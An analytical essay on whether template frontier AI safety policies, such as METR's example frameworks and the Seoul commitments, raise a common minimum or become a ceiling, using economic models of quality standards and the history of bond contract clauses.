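# Do template safety policies pull AI developers toward a common floor?

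## What a template safety policy is, and what a common floor would look like

A template policy is a reference text that many organisations can adopt or adapt instead of writing their own rules. Police departments use templates for their manuals, towns for their building codes, and programmers for their software licences. In artificial intelligence, templates apply to frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven more companies had published their own by the end of 2025. Over the same period, nonprofits and governments published several texts on what these frameworks should contain.

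People disagree about how those texts affect developers. Some expect a template to raise standards at the companies with the weakest policies or none, while others expect it to hold back the strictest companies by giving them a respectable standard to retreat to. Others suspect that the documents will become more alike without changing what the companies do. Police manuals, building codes and licences provide decades of evidence on the same dispute, but the evidence on AI comes from about a dozen companies over little more than three years.

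### What a frontier safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared the published frameworks several times. Its December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), breaks them into nine elements. A developer starts with risk categories, the routes by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each category, the developer sets a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Others restrict what users can do with the model. The developer then states the conditions under which it will stop deploying or developing a model. The remaining elements, on governance,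 cover when to test, how hard to push a model to reveal its full ability, who checks that staff follow the policy, and how the company may change it.

The core of a template safety policy is a conditional promise, usually called an if-then commitment. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer must ensure that no user can get that help from the model and that nobody can steal the weights. If it cannot keep users from getting that help, it does not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and develops no further models with such abilities until its security is good enough. How much such a commitment binds a developer depends on details that a policy's headings do not show, such as what counts as help and which test determines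 whether a model can provide it.

### The reference texts from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. A week later, on 26 September, ARC Evals published the first public proposal, a general account of such policies. ARC Evals was a testing group inside the Alignment Research Center that became the independent organization METR that December. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the broader framework that inspired its policy, although ARC Evals had not yet published a template for it to copy.

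ARC Evals (now METR) asked for five components in a safety policy: limits (which observed abilities would make it unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, response (including readiness to pause) and accountability. A companion guide offered sample language for each, the earliest template wording in this field, and some guidance on much simpler policies for developers behind the frontier. Under the proposal, a developer that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had exhausted other remedies, might in some scenarios continue past its own limits, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It edited its post that October, after readers worried that people would treat such policies as a substitute for regulation.

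The UK government published the next text, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, on 27 October 2023, five days before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Ministers had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in time for the summit, and readers could compare those policies with the document. It lists nine processes. The first, "responsible capability scaling", is close to what ARC Evals had proposed: set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The government called the list a "potential menu" and said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination. Anthropic's response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, used the government's heading to present the policy the company had adopted the month before.

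At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the menu of options became closer to an obligation, though still a voluntary one, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Under the full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how the company chose them, describe the safeguards, and assign responsibility and resources inside the company. Signatories also agreed to be open about how they were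 carrying out these commitments, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They would not develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold.

The Seoul text is like a list of headings that each company must fill in. It supplies no wording for a company to copy into its own policy, and it lets each company set its own thresholds. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the paragraphs to see which companies already complied, but acknowledges that this doesn't show where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are sufficient.

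The commitments seem to have worked, up to a point, in getting companies to publish something. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR (2025) had already counted twelve in March, weeks after the French summit, and still counted twelve in December, which suggests that the deadline mattered. The December list includes ten of the original sixteen signatories. The missing six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

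METR's "Common Elements" series was at first purely descriptive. The first edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition checked whether nine newer policies had the same components, and the December edition set passages from European and Californian rules beside the company excerpts. In the December edition, METR stresses that each policy is unique. But a list of what the leaders' policies have in common is also a convenient checklist for anyone writing a new one, and METR later used it as a source for template text.

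### METR's two example frameworks

The simpler of the two is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an undated draft that METR calls a "basic template". It is meant for developers whose models are less capable than the best ones. These developers begin with lightweight tests, then move to fuller evaluations and stricter safeguards once a model reaches a general ability threshold, scores too well on tests related to weapons, hacking or AI research, or has special training on chemical or biological data. The template leaves the numerical thresholds blank. It lists the scores of well-known models beside the name of each test, with a line for the developer's own limit. It also has empty brackets for the committee that approves changes, the outside auditor and the person responsible.

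Where METR does fill in an example, it is now out of date. METR suggests the frontier of early 2024 as the general threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, freely downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, so even they must have passed that threshold some time ago.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, first issued in April 2025, is far longer and comes closest to a complete template for a frontier developer. It is written in the first person plural, as if by a hypothetical company. METR released it into the public domain under the Creative Commons Zero licence, so anyone may copy it without permission or credit. It was available in English, French and simplified Chinese, each as a PDF and an editable Word file. It draws mainly on the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and secondarily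 on "Common Elements". METR stated that the text did not represent its view of an ideal framework and had not undergone legal review for compliance with the code.

The example covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it has a place for a level of unacceptable risk, a justification, scenarios, tests, safeguards and the safeguards' likely limitations. METR filled in some sections much more than others. The cyber section is nearly finished prose, with six scenarios and a list of safeguards. The manipulation section has dots where the justification and scenarios should be, and a note in brackets that the definition is vague and needs sharpening. In other bracketed notes, METR tells the developer to describe its planned safeguards in whatever detail it has, to add tests, or to edit a sample list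 of security measures. In another, METR asks the developer to choose from a list of times to assess a model but, despite its disclaimer, recommends two: at each doubling of effective computing power, and before the model takes on significant internal operations.

METR has revised the text twice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the August edition, follows the final version of the EU code. It made the sample commitments stricter for models that pose chemical and biological weapons risks. The developer now had to verify that thousands of hours of attempted attacks could not produce a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round all the safeguards, and promise not to release the model's weights. One commitment for models that can automate AI research became weaker. Before anyone developed such a model, the April text required security at level 4 or above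 on a scale from the research institute RAND, which is meant to withstand the routine operations of leading hacking organisations. The August text required level 3 or higher, enough to stop most malicious attackers. METR had noted in April that level 4 measures did not yet exist, and it also redefined the trigger for the requirement, so the two versions are not strictly comparable. Even so, a company that copied the template in April would have made different commitments from one that copied it in August.

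The November edition, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), added coverage of California's SB 53 and a key showing which passages come from the EU rules, the Californian law or neither. In its disclaimer, the bluntest of the three, METR states that it does not believe the text is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it does not recommend the text apart from what regulation requires. METR also notes that signatories of the EU code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, so on METR's own account a signatory that adopted the example unchanged would fall short. On its *Published company policies* page, METR describes both example frameworks as illustrative only and not as recommendations, and offers to talk to laboratories exploring a policy of their own.

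There is no public evidence that any developer has reused the wording of either text. This is only weak evidence that none has, since the licence on the longer one doesn't require credit, and uncredited copying would show up only in a line-by-line comparison with the company frameworks. The nearest case is G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which says it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR" (SaferAI is another nonprofit). But according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025), G42 launched the framework in February 2025, two months before the longer example existed, and presented it as the culmination of its Seoul pledge. The pre-frontier draft might have been available by then. G42's passage on biological weapons has the same two parts as METR's (a novice who manages to build a weapon, and help towards a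 worse one), but so do OpenAI's and Magic's, and the wording differs. G42 did take advice from people who write templates, and developers may well be influenced this way more often than by copying the templates themselves.

### Floor, ceiling and two kinds of convergence

A floor is a level of commitment that every adopter meets or exceeds. A ceiling is a level that adopters have reason not to exceed, whether or not a rule forbids it. The reason might be cost, or a lawyer's warning that promising more than is common practice only gives the company another promise it could break. The same text can be a floor for one company and a ceiling for another.

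Safety policies can converge in form, by sharing headings, risk categories and wording, without converging in substance, which requires organisations to be bound to the same things and to do them. Anthropic's answer to the UK government is a small example, because it listed commitments Anthropic already had under the government's heading. METR's pre-frontier draft could produce the same result on a larger scale. Suppose two developers adopt it word for word, but one writes 60 per cent in the blank for a general knowledge test and the other writes 90. The first must then begin its serious evaluations with a much weaker model.

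An invented example shows how these outcomes differ. Suppose five developers' commitments are scored out of 100 for how much they demand, and then a template that scores 20 appears. Here are the scores before the template and three possible results. The standard deviation measures spread and is roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean.

| | Scores | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
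|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the template | 0, 0, 10, 30, 50 | 0 | 50 | 18 | 19.4 |
| Floor raised | 20, 20, 20, 30, 50 | 20 | 50 | 28 | 11.7 |
| Floor become ceiling | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Identical headings only | 0, 0, 10, 30, 50 | 0 | 50 | 18 | 19.4 |

When the floor becomes a ceiling, the two leading developers lose 40 points between them and the other three gain 50. The mean still rises, from 18 to 20, so a study that reported only averages would record an improvement. The median would be even more misleading, because it rises from 10 to 20 whether the leaders keep their scores or drop. The spread shrinks in both cases, so a narrower spread is not by itself a sign of success. Distinguishing a raised floor from a lowered top requires the lowest score, the highest score and the spread together. The last row requires a different measure, a score for what the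 developers have bound themselves to do, because a count of shared headings would show complete agreement there even though nothing had changed.

Even in the full set of figures, the mean gives every developer the same weight. If the company that falls from 50 to 20 also builds the most capable models, its lost 30 points may matter more than everything the laggards gained. The table also compares each developer with its own past, when it should compare each with what it would have done without the template. If a company would have risen from 50 to 70 but stays at 50 because the template requires only 20, the template has acted as a ceiling, yet the company would appear in the table under "floor raised".

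## The view that templates raise the floor

In the hopeful view, templates make it easier for developers with thin safety policies or none to adopt a ready-made one. If many developers adopt the same text, outsiders can compare their promises. A strict company then has less reason to fear that a laxer rival will undercut it.

### What a ready-made text saves

A serious safety framework is hard to write from scratch. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a complete system as "actionable guidelines". Campos and colleagues found that companies' own frameworks generally ignored the literature on risk management, so they borrowed from aviation and nuclear power. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then uses that tolerance to determine how strong its safeguards must be at each warning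 level on a test, and bases its if-then commitments on the result.

A template like this gives a small developer expertise and saves it time, but it leaves the most important number, the risk tolerance, blank. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set that number, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until a regulator does the same for AI, each company chooses its own number, just as it fills in the blanks in METR's pre-frontier draft.

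The saving in drafting costs is probably the weakest part of the case that templates raise the floor. Eight months after METR released its long example, six of the Seoul signatories, including IBM and Samsung, were still missing from its list. Those two companies can afford to write a policy, so the lack of a free text is unlikely to explain their absence. Drafting costs little compared with the security, testing and staff that a policy commits a company to, and a template doesn't reduce those expenses. A template is more likely to help a small developer that wants a policy and doesn't know where to begin.

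### A common minimum and a shared test

A better argument is that templates make companies' policies easier to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that the leading companies define dangerous abilities in different terms and often use private tests to check for them. A company can therefore release models quickly under a loose threshold while claiming to keep much the same commitments as its competitors. Once one company does this, the others "face pressure to match it rather than maintain stricter safeguards". They propose "a common minimum floor together with a shared measurement procedure", which leaves any company free to be stricter.

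They tried to work out such a floor for three risks. For cyberattacks, they proposed testing models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed the whole attack even once within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). No model released before 2026 had done so. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for cyber risk, so the company classified its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold, so it required no added safeguards for Mythos Preview, the more capable attacker, whatever precautions the company took outside the policy. The proposed floor would have covered both models. This is the best single piece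 of evidence for the view, because the company with the gap had published the first framework.

The test still needs work. Anterola and colleagues don't want the floor to depend on one lucky run, so they would trigger it only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent, so the rule offers no protection against luck.

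Anterola and colleagues could not set a floor for biological weapons. The companies' wording already overlaps at the lower level of danger, but the researchers call that convergence "only textual". They found no test that is still hard for the best models, is accepted across companies, and covers the whole path to a weapon.

For the automation of AI research, they looked for the "minimum common denominator" of the thresholds at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and settled on a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which can amount to the same thing, because a year at double speed and three months at five times the speed both yield twelve months of progress beyond the trend. On a composite index of test scores, Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors at about 2.7 times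 the earlier trend, well short of five times.

They describe this threshold as conservative and therefore "a floor that all companies should be willing to accept". But leading developers have already accepted it, so it adds no new requirement for them. It can raise standards only at developers with a weaker threshold or none, and only if they adopt it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that no existing body could enforce a shared floor. California's SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for falling short of a common one.

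### The race to the top

The companies describe safety as a shared problem. In statements Anterola and colleagues collected, Anthropic calls it "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI assesses "marginal risk", which depends partly on what other developers do.

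These statements support a common floor, but they can also serve as excuses. A company has little reason to go first if safeguards work only when everyone has them. If it counts only the risk it adds, each lax rival reduces what it has to do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky writes that the company's policy always allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, collective action was also Anthropic's main justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Supporters of a floor can fairly reply that companies would lose this excuse if their rivals met a common minimum.

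Anthropic's original argument was more optimistic. Its first policy implied that the company would pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. An ambitious company would then have to do safety research to be allowed to build its next model. Anthropic hoped that if other leading laboratories adopted the policy as a standard, the result would be a "race to the top" in which "competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems". An introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* extended this hope to governments, with companies and countries building on each other's ideas. The argument depends on other laboratories adopting the policy, because a company that pauses alone loses ground, so the race to the top needs something like a common floor before it can begin.

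Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its policy had encouraged others, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The timing fits, but ARC Evals and the British government were pressing for such policies at the same time, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed. Anthropic also said that it could manage the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 on its own, but that the strongest ones might be impossible without collective action. It gave the example of RAND's highest security level, which RAND considers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

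### How a minimum helps buyers who cannot judge quality

Economists have studied minimum quality standards since the 1970s, mostly as rules that sellers must obey. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, looked at markets where buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. In an invented example, goods range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Owners want at least $1 per point of quality, and buyers who could see the quality would pay $1.50 per point, so every good could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers know only the average quality of the goods on offer. At a price of $60, owners offer only goods of quality 60 or below, so the average is 30 and buyers will pay only $45. At $45, owners withdraw the goods of quality above 45, the average falls again, and eventually nobody trades.

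Now suppose a regulator bans goods with a quality below 20. At a price of $60, the goods on offer range in quality from 20 to 60 and average 40, so buyers will pay exactly $60. The ban has brought back sellers whose goods are well above the minimum. A minimum of 34 would bring back every seller with goods between 34 and 100. A minimum of 60 would keep out goods between 34 and 60 for no benefit.

Whether a minimum standard helps therefore depends on its level and on the kind of market. According to a summary of the model on the blog Healthcare Economist, a minimum helps most when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, and when quality is cheap to provide. Leland thought certification, which informs buyers without excluding any seller, would probably work better than a minimum. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that markets of this kind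 tend to deteriorate, but found that with different assumptions about sellers' costs, licensing is not always desirable.

Leland also expected a profession that sets its own standard to set it too high. A high standard keeps competitors out only if somebody enforces it. A voluntary AI template excludes nobody, so its drafters are more likely to set the standard too low in order to get everyone to sign.

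An industry can sometimes enforce its own standards. In *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality*, Kranton (2003) shows that competition for customers can eliminate the price premium that makes quality worth providing, and that an industry association able to punish members may preserve that premium. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, Gehrig and Jost (1995) find that suppliers are less inclined to form such a body when there are many members to monitor or monitoring is expensive. Frontier AI has few companies, which helps, but checking their safeguards requires access to private tests and security systems.

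### How a minimum can improve the best firm

Ronnen (1991) found in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* that a minimum quality standard can lead the firm with the better product to improve it, even though it already exceeds the standard. In this model, two firms choose their quality and then compete on price. Higher quality costs more to develop but no more per copy sold, which is roughly true of software. Buyers can see quality, and some will pay more for it than others. Each firm wants its product to differ from its rival's, since similar products force both to cut prices.

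*Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity* (Boccard and Wauthy, 2004) gives formulas for a simple version in which the better firm's quality is fixed and the rival can choose any quality up to that level at no cost. If the better firm's quality is 100, the rival chooses 57, because matching the leader would lead to a price war. The first two rows below use these formulas. The third extends the model by letting the better firm improve by ten points. Revenue is per potential customer, before development costs.

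| | Better firm's quality | Rival's quality | Better firm's price | Rival's price | Better firm's revenue | Rival's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100 | 57 | 25.0 | 7.1 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| Minimum of 80 | 100 | 80 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Minimum of 80, better firm improves | 110 | 80 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 2.0 |

The minimum halves the better firm's price, because its rival is now much closer in quality. Suppose the ten-point improvement costs 3.1 to develop. It would raise the better firm's revenue by 2.9 without the minimum and by 3.4 with it, so the firm makes the improvement only if there is a minimum. The better firm still earns less than before the minimum, while buyers get better products at lower prices. Ronnen adds that the case for a minimum is stronger for safety products, which also benefit people who didn't buy them.

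The result depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the development costs but had the firms compete on quantity, and found that a mild minimum then lowers total welfare. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, explains that both firms lose, and their combined losses exceed consumers' gains. Average quality still rises, so Valletti's result weakens the claim that a minimum is worthwhile more than the claim that it raises quality. The welfare total also leaves out bystanders, who have the most at stake in a catastrophe.

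Adding a third firm is a bigger problem for the hopeful view. Pezzino describes a 1998 model by Scarpa in which three firms compete on price. When a minimum raises the weakest firm's quality, the middle firm improves too, but the best firm has less to gain from its position and lowers its quality, and average quality falls. In Pezzino's own model, where three firms compete on quantity, the best firm improves by only about 0.012 points for each point that the minimum adds at the bottom, and the middle firm's quality falls slightly. *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard* (Farzin and Akao, 2013) finds that even with two firms, a minimum of intermediate strictness leads the firm with lower quality costs to cut its quality. There are many more than two AI companies, and although they post prices, as in Ronnen's model, their limited computing capacity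 makes quantity competition plausible too.

### Whether buyers of AI reward safety

In Ronnen's model, the better firm improves because buyers notice the difference in quality and pay for it. Customers of AI companies can see a model's price and speed and test it on their own work, but they cannot easily see how well the company protects the model's weights or how often users get round its safeguards. Even an auditor would need data that Anterola and colleagues think may not be public, such as how often identity checks admit the wrong people. A shared test with published results would help, much as certification does in Leland's account.

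But better information alone would not be enough. A bank that buys access to a model gains little from the seller's precautions against biological weapons, because the victims of an attack would mostly be strangers. Even if the bank knew exactly how safe each model was, it might choose the cheaper one, or the one that refused fewer requests. A safer developer would then have no commercial reason to stay ahead of a rising floor. A voluntary template cannot make a company provide safety that its customers won't pay for, though a binding minimum could still force the laggards to improve.

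Ronnen's better firm improves in order to charge more, but some developers have other motives. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. It is holding back products it could sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily, but presents them as progress towards principles he wants written into law.

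## The view that a template becomes a ceiling

Anthropic did more than any template requires when it held back models it could have sold. On the pessimistic view, such restraint becomes rarer once a respectable standard exists, because a company that exceeds the standard has to pay for the extra precautions and explain them, while one that only meets it can cite the standard in its defense. Most of the research behind this view concerns commercial contracts, where lawyers copy standard clauses from one deal to the next and sometimes keep a clause that almost everyone thinks is bad.

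### Why a company might stop at the standard

Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, explain why a lawyer might use a standard clause even when a custom one would serve the client better. Clients can't easily judge the drafting, so they judge the lawyer by how the contract turns out. If a clause fails, its lawyer is less exposed to blame when many other lawyers have used the same one. In one economic model they draw on, managers copy each other for this reason even when they expect a different choice to pay better. In another, only people with very good or very bad reputations depart from the standard.

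Staff who write an AI company's safety policy are in a similar position, but they would also be blamed if a policy stricter than the standard delayed a product. Nobody would blame them for that strictness after an accident, but a delay is much easier to see than an accident that didn't happen. The wish to share blame could therefore push strict companies down to the standard as well as lax ones up to it.

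A template can also shape a company's idea of what is reasonable. Kahan and Klausner describe a survey in which the psychologist Plous asked students how likely a nuclear war was. Students who first considered whether the chance was above or below 1 per cent put it at 10.8 per cent. Those who first considered 90 per cent put it at 25.7 per cent, and those who saw no figure put it at 19.1 per cent. The figures in METR's example framework could act as similar anchors. In the August 2025 edition, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it can succeed half the time at hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. METR tells developers to feel free to choose something else. Even so, a company that would have picked two hours may weaken its policy by moving closer to eight, while one that would have picked forty may strengthen its policy by doing the same.

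Anyone who departs from a standard must also justify the departure. *If Boilerplate Could Talk* draws on interviews with over a hundred officials who handled government bond contracts in 28 countries. They treated following the "market standard" as an imperative, and often seemed to regard the content of a standard term as secondary. People in the same market told Choi and Gulati (2004), in *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, that a lawyer who changes a clause has to explain the change to the banks selling the bonds, which dislike the delay. A court might also treat the new wording as an admission about what the old wording meant. An AI company that tightens a threshold similarly invites questions about the models it released under the looser one.

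Finally, critics can hold a stricter promise against the company that made it. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, devoted the first half of a two-part response to the abandoned commitments and how far Anthropic had broken its promises. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contains a similar complaint about OpenAI, which released GPT-5.3-Codex that month without, in the watchdog's view, all the safeguards its own framework called for. Neither company could have been accused of breaking its promises on these points if it had made none. California's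 SB 53 adds a penalty for companies that break their own frameworks. Police departments have a similar reason to keep their rules minimal, since a plaintiff can quote them in court.

Anthropic's critics objected to its retreat, not to the strictness of its original policy. But a company that doesn't know whether it can keep a promise has a reason to promise less. Strict promises may also distort a company's testing. GovAI reports that Anthropic said its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

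### Learning benefits and network benefits

Inferior terms can also survive among firms that are neither timid nor biased. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, argue that a clause becomes more valuable when many firms use it, whatever its wording.

Learning benefits come from a clause's past use. Other firms have already found the drafting errors, courts have ruled on what the words mean, and investors know how to price the clause. Network benefits depend on how many firms will use the clause in the future. If many do, courts will keep clarifying it, and many lawyers and analysts will know it well. Early users create learning benefits for later ones and get nothing in return, whereas firms that use a clause at the same time provide network benefits to each other.

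Either kind of benefit can keep a bad clause in place. Suppose that five firms use an old clause, and a better one would be worth 3 points more to each of them. The first firm to adopt it would lose 4 points to drafting and legal uncertainty, after which the others could copy it without that loss. If all five switched, they would gain a net 11 points together, but the first firm would end up 1 point worse off, so each waits for another to go first.

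Now suppose that drafting is free, but each firm gains 2 points for every other firm that uses the same clause. By itself, the old clause is worth 10 points and the new one 13.

| Other firms that have already switched | Value of keeping the old clause | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 13 |
| 1 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 | 12 | 19 |
| 4 | 10 | 21 |

When everyone uses the old clause, each firm has 18 points. A firm that switches alone drops to 13, so no firm switches, although all five would have 21 if they switched together. The second firm to switch would also lose, but by one point. Once two have switched, the rest gain by switching.

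A clause can outlive the conditions it suited, or it can be poor from the start. It can also spread to firms that would do better with a different one, which is roughly what happens if a strict AI company settles for a template written for everybody. Kahan and Klausner tested their theory on event risk covenants, clauses in late-1980s bonds that protected investors against events such as takeovers. They found moderate to strong evidence of learning or network benefits, and of costs that discourage firms from switching. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* cites the covenants' standard remedy, a right to sell the bond back at face value, as a seemingly inferior term that persisted among sophisticated parties.

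The theory fits safety frameworks less well. Courts haven't spent decades ruling on capability thresholds, and bond markets don't price them. A shared framework has some network benefits, since outside testers and regulators can reuse their work, but a company can keep most of these benefits while promising more. If two companies use the same test and one adds safeguards at a lower score, outsiders can still compare them easily. Network benefits therefore better explain why companies would share headings and tests than why they would stop at the same level of strictness.

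The example also assumes that every company prefers the new clause. A stricter safety promise costs a company money and mostly protects other people, so some companies would refuse it even if all their rivals were ready to switch.

### How the wording of sovereign bonds changed

The best evidence that an entrenched standard can change is Choi and Gulati's study of 155 bonds that 34 governments issued under New York law between January 1995 and February 2004. These bonds generally required every bondholder to agree before a government could reduce or postpone its payments. A single investor could therefore block a rescue deal and demand extra money. Bonds under English law commonly let a large majority bind the rest. International officials had spent almost a decade urging governments to put such clauses in their New York bonds, with little success.

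In 2000 Ecuador found a way around the unanimity rule, which covered only payment terms. A majority of bondholders could change most other terms, such as which country's law governed the bond. Investors who accepted Ecuador's offer of new bonds voted, as they gave up their old ones, for changes that made the old bonds less valuable, so anyone who refused the offer would be left with a worse bond.

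This gave Choi and Gulati a natural test. If governments and investors had wanted unanimity, they would have closed the gap in the next bonds by protecting the other terms too, whereas if they had used the clause mainly because it was standard, they would probably have left the clause unchanged. The table shows how many bonds allowed changes to payment terms without unanimity, among those whose voting rule Choi and Gulati could classify. The scores are averages for how hard a bond's terms were to change, from 3 (easiest) to 12 (hardest), grouped by the country's credit rating.

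| Period | Bonds with a majority clause | Score, high rating | Score, medium rating | Score, low rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1995 to October 2000 | 1 of 57 | 6.67 | 7.65 | 7.00 |
| November 2000 to January 2003 | 5 of 56 | 5.89 | 7.43 | 7.67 |
| February 2003 to February 2004 | 20 of 32 | 5.25 | 5.67 | 5.00 |

Investors protested angrily, but none of the three scores changed significantly in the two years after Ecuador's deal. In February 2003, Mexico issued a bond with a 75 per cent clause, and investors did not demand a significantly higher interest rate. Brazil, South Africa, Turkey, Italy and others soon adopted majority clauses too, while Israel, China and the Philippines kept unanimity. Choi and Gulati think Ecuador's deal made this change easier, because the market had gained experience of deals without unanimity and the larger step to majority clauses had become less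 uncertain.

A better text was already available. *Public Symbol in Private Contract* (Gelpern and Gulati, 2006) points out that Kazakhstan had issued New York bonds with a 75 per cent clause in 1997, but almost nobody noticed or copied them. The usual explanation is that the London offices of New York law firms had reused English wording in such bonds without realising what it did. Mexico's use of the clause, by contrast, attracted attention, and Mexico's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, had many other clients. The firm represented the issuing government in 69 of the 155 bonds. After February 2003, the firm's clients' bonds were significantly easier to change than others, even after Choi and Gulati allowed for credit rating and the size of the issue. They found no such effect for the busiest banks or the banks' busiest law firm.

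The invented example suggests why a large law firm matters. If one firm advises three of the five companies and moves them together, each drops only from 18 points to 17. The other two then gain by following, and all five reach 21. In *The Dynamics of Contract Evolution*, Posner, Choi and Gulati found a similar sequence in sovereign bonds, where marginal law firms experimented first and dominant ones led later.

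Once the old standard had gone, lawyers began to compete over what should replace it. Brazil chose a majority of 85 per cent, and Uruguay kept 75 but added protections against governments rigging the vote. Gulati and Gelpern (2009), in *Innovation After the Revolution*, conclude that a shock can dislodge a standard term without replacing it, so that the old wording becomes a starting point for customised versions. This is encouraging for anyone worried that templates will become ceilings in AI, where companies still revise their frameworks often.

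Choi and Gulati acknowledge that repeated financial crises may have changed what governments wanted, which would weaken their test. Their statistical model also leaves out the International Monetary Fund's proposal to impose a solution by law, a threat that may have helped move the market. The new standard was also no stricter for governments, because a majority clause is a weaker promise to each individual investor, even if it leaves investors as a group better off. The study is good evidence that a fixed standard can change quickly, but it gives no reason to expect AI companies' standards to become stricter when they change.

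### Improving the text once for everybody

The best reply to the ceiling argument is that a shared text can be improved once for everybody. In the invented example, no firm wants to go first. If all five take their wording from one drafter, and the drafter puts the better clause in the next edition, they can go from 18 points to 21 together, and no firm has to explain why it is stricter than its rivals. This works only if the drafter regularly publishes new editions and the firms adopt them.

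METR was an active drafter in 2025, and it published its August and November editions side by side so that readers could see the changes. New editions could help companies change their policies together. Choi, Scott and Gulati (2019) found in *Revising Boilerplate* that widespread revision of a contract clause depends on industry-wide events that signal to lawyers that others are likely to revise theirs too. A new edition of a template could be such an event if enough companies used it.

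But METR revised its template when the rules changed, not on a fixed timetable. The November edition added the aim of meeting or exceeding the requirements of the EU code and SB 53. A drafter who works this way will probably raise its standards about as much as regulators raise theirs. An update can also lower the standard for everybody, as METR's August edition did on security for models that can automate AI research.

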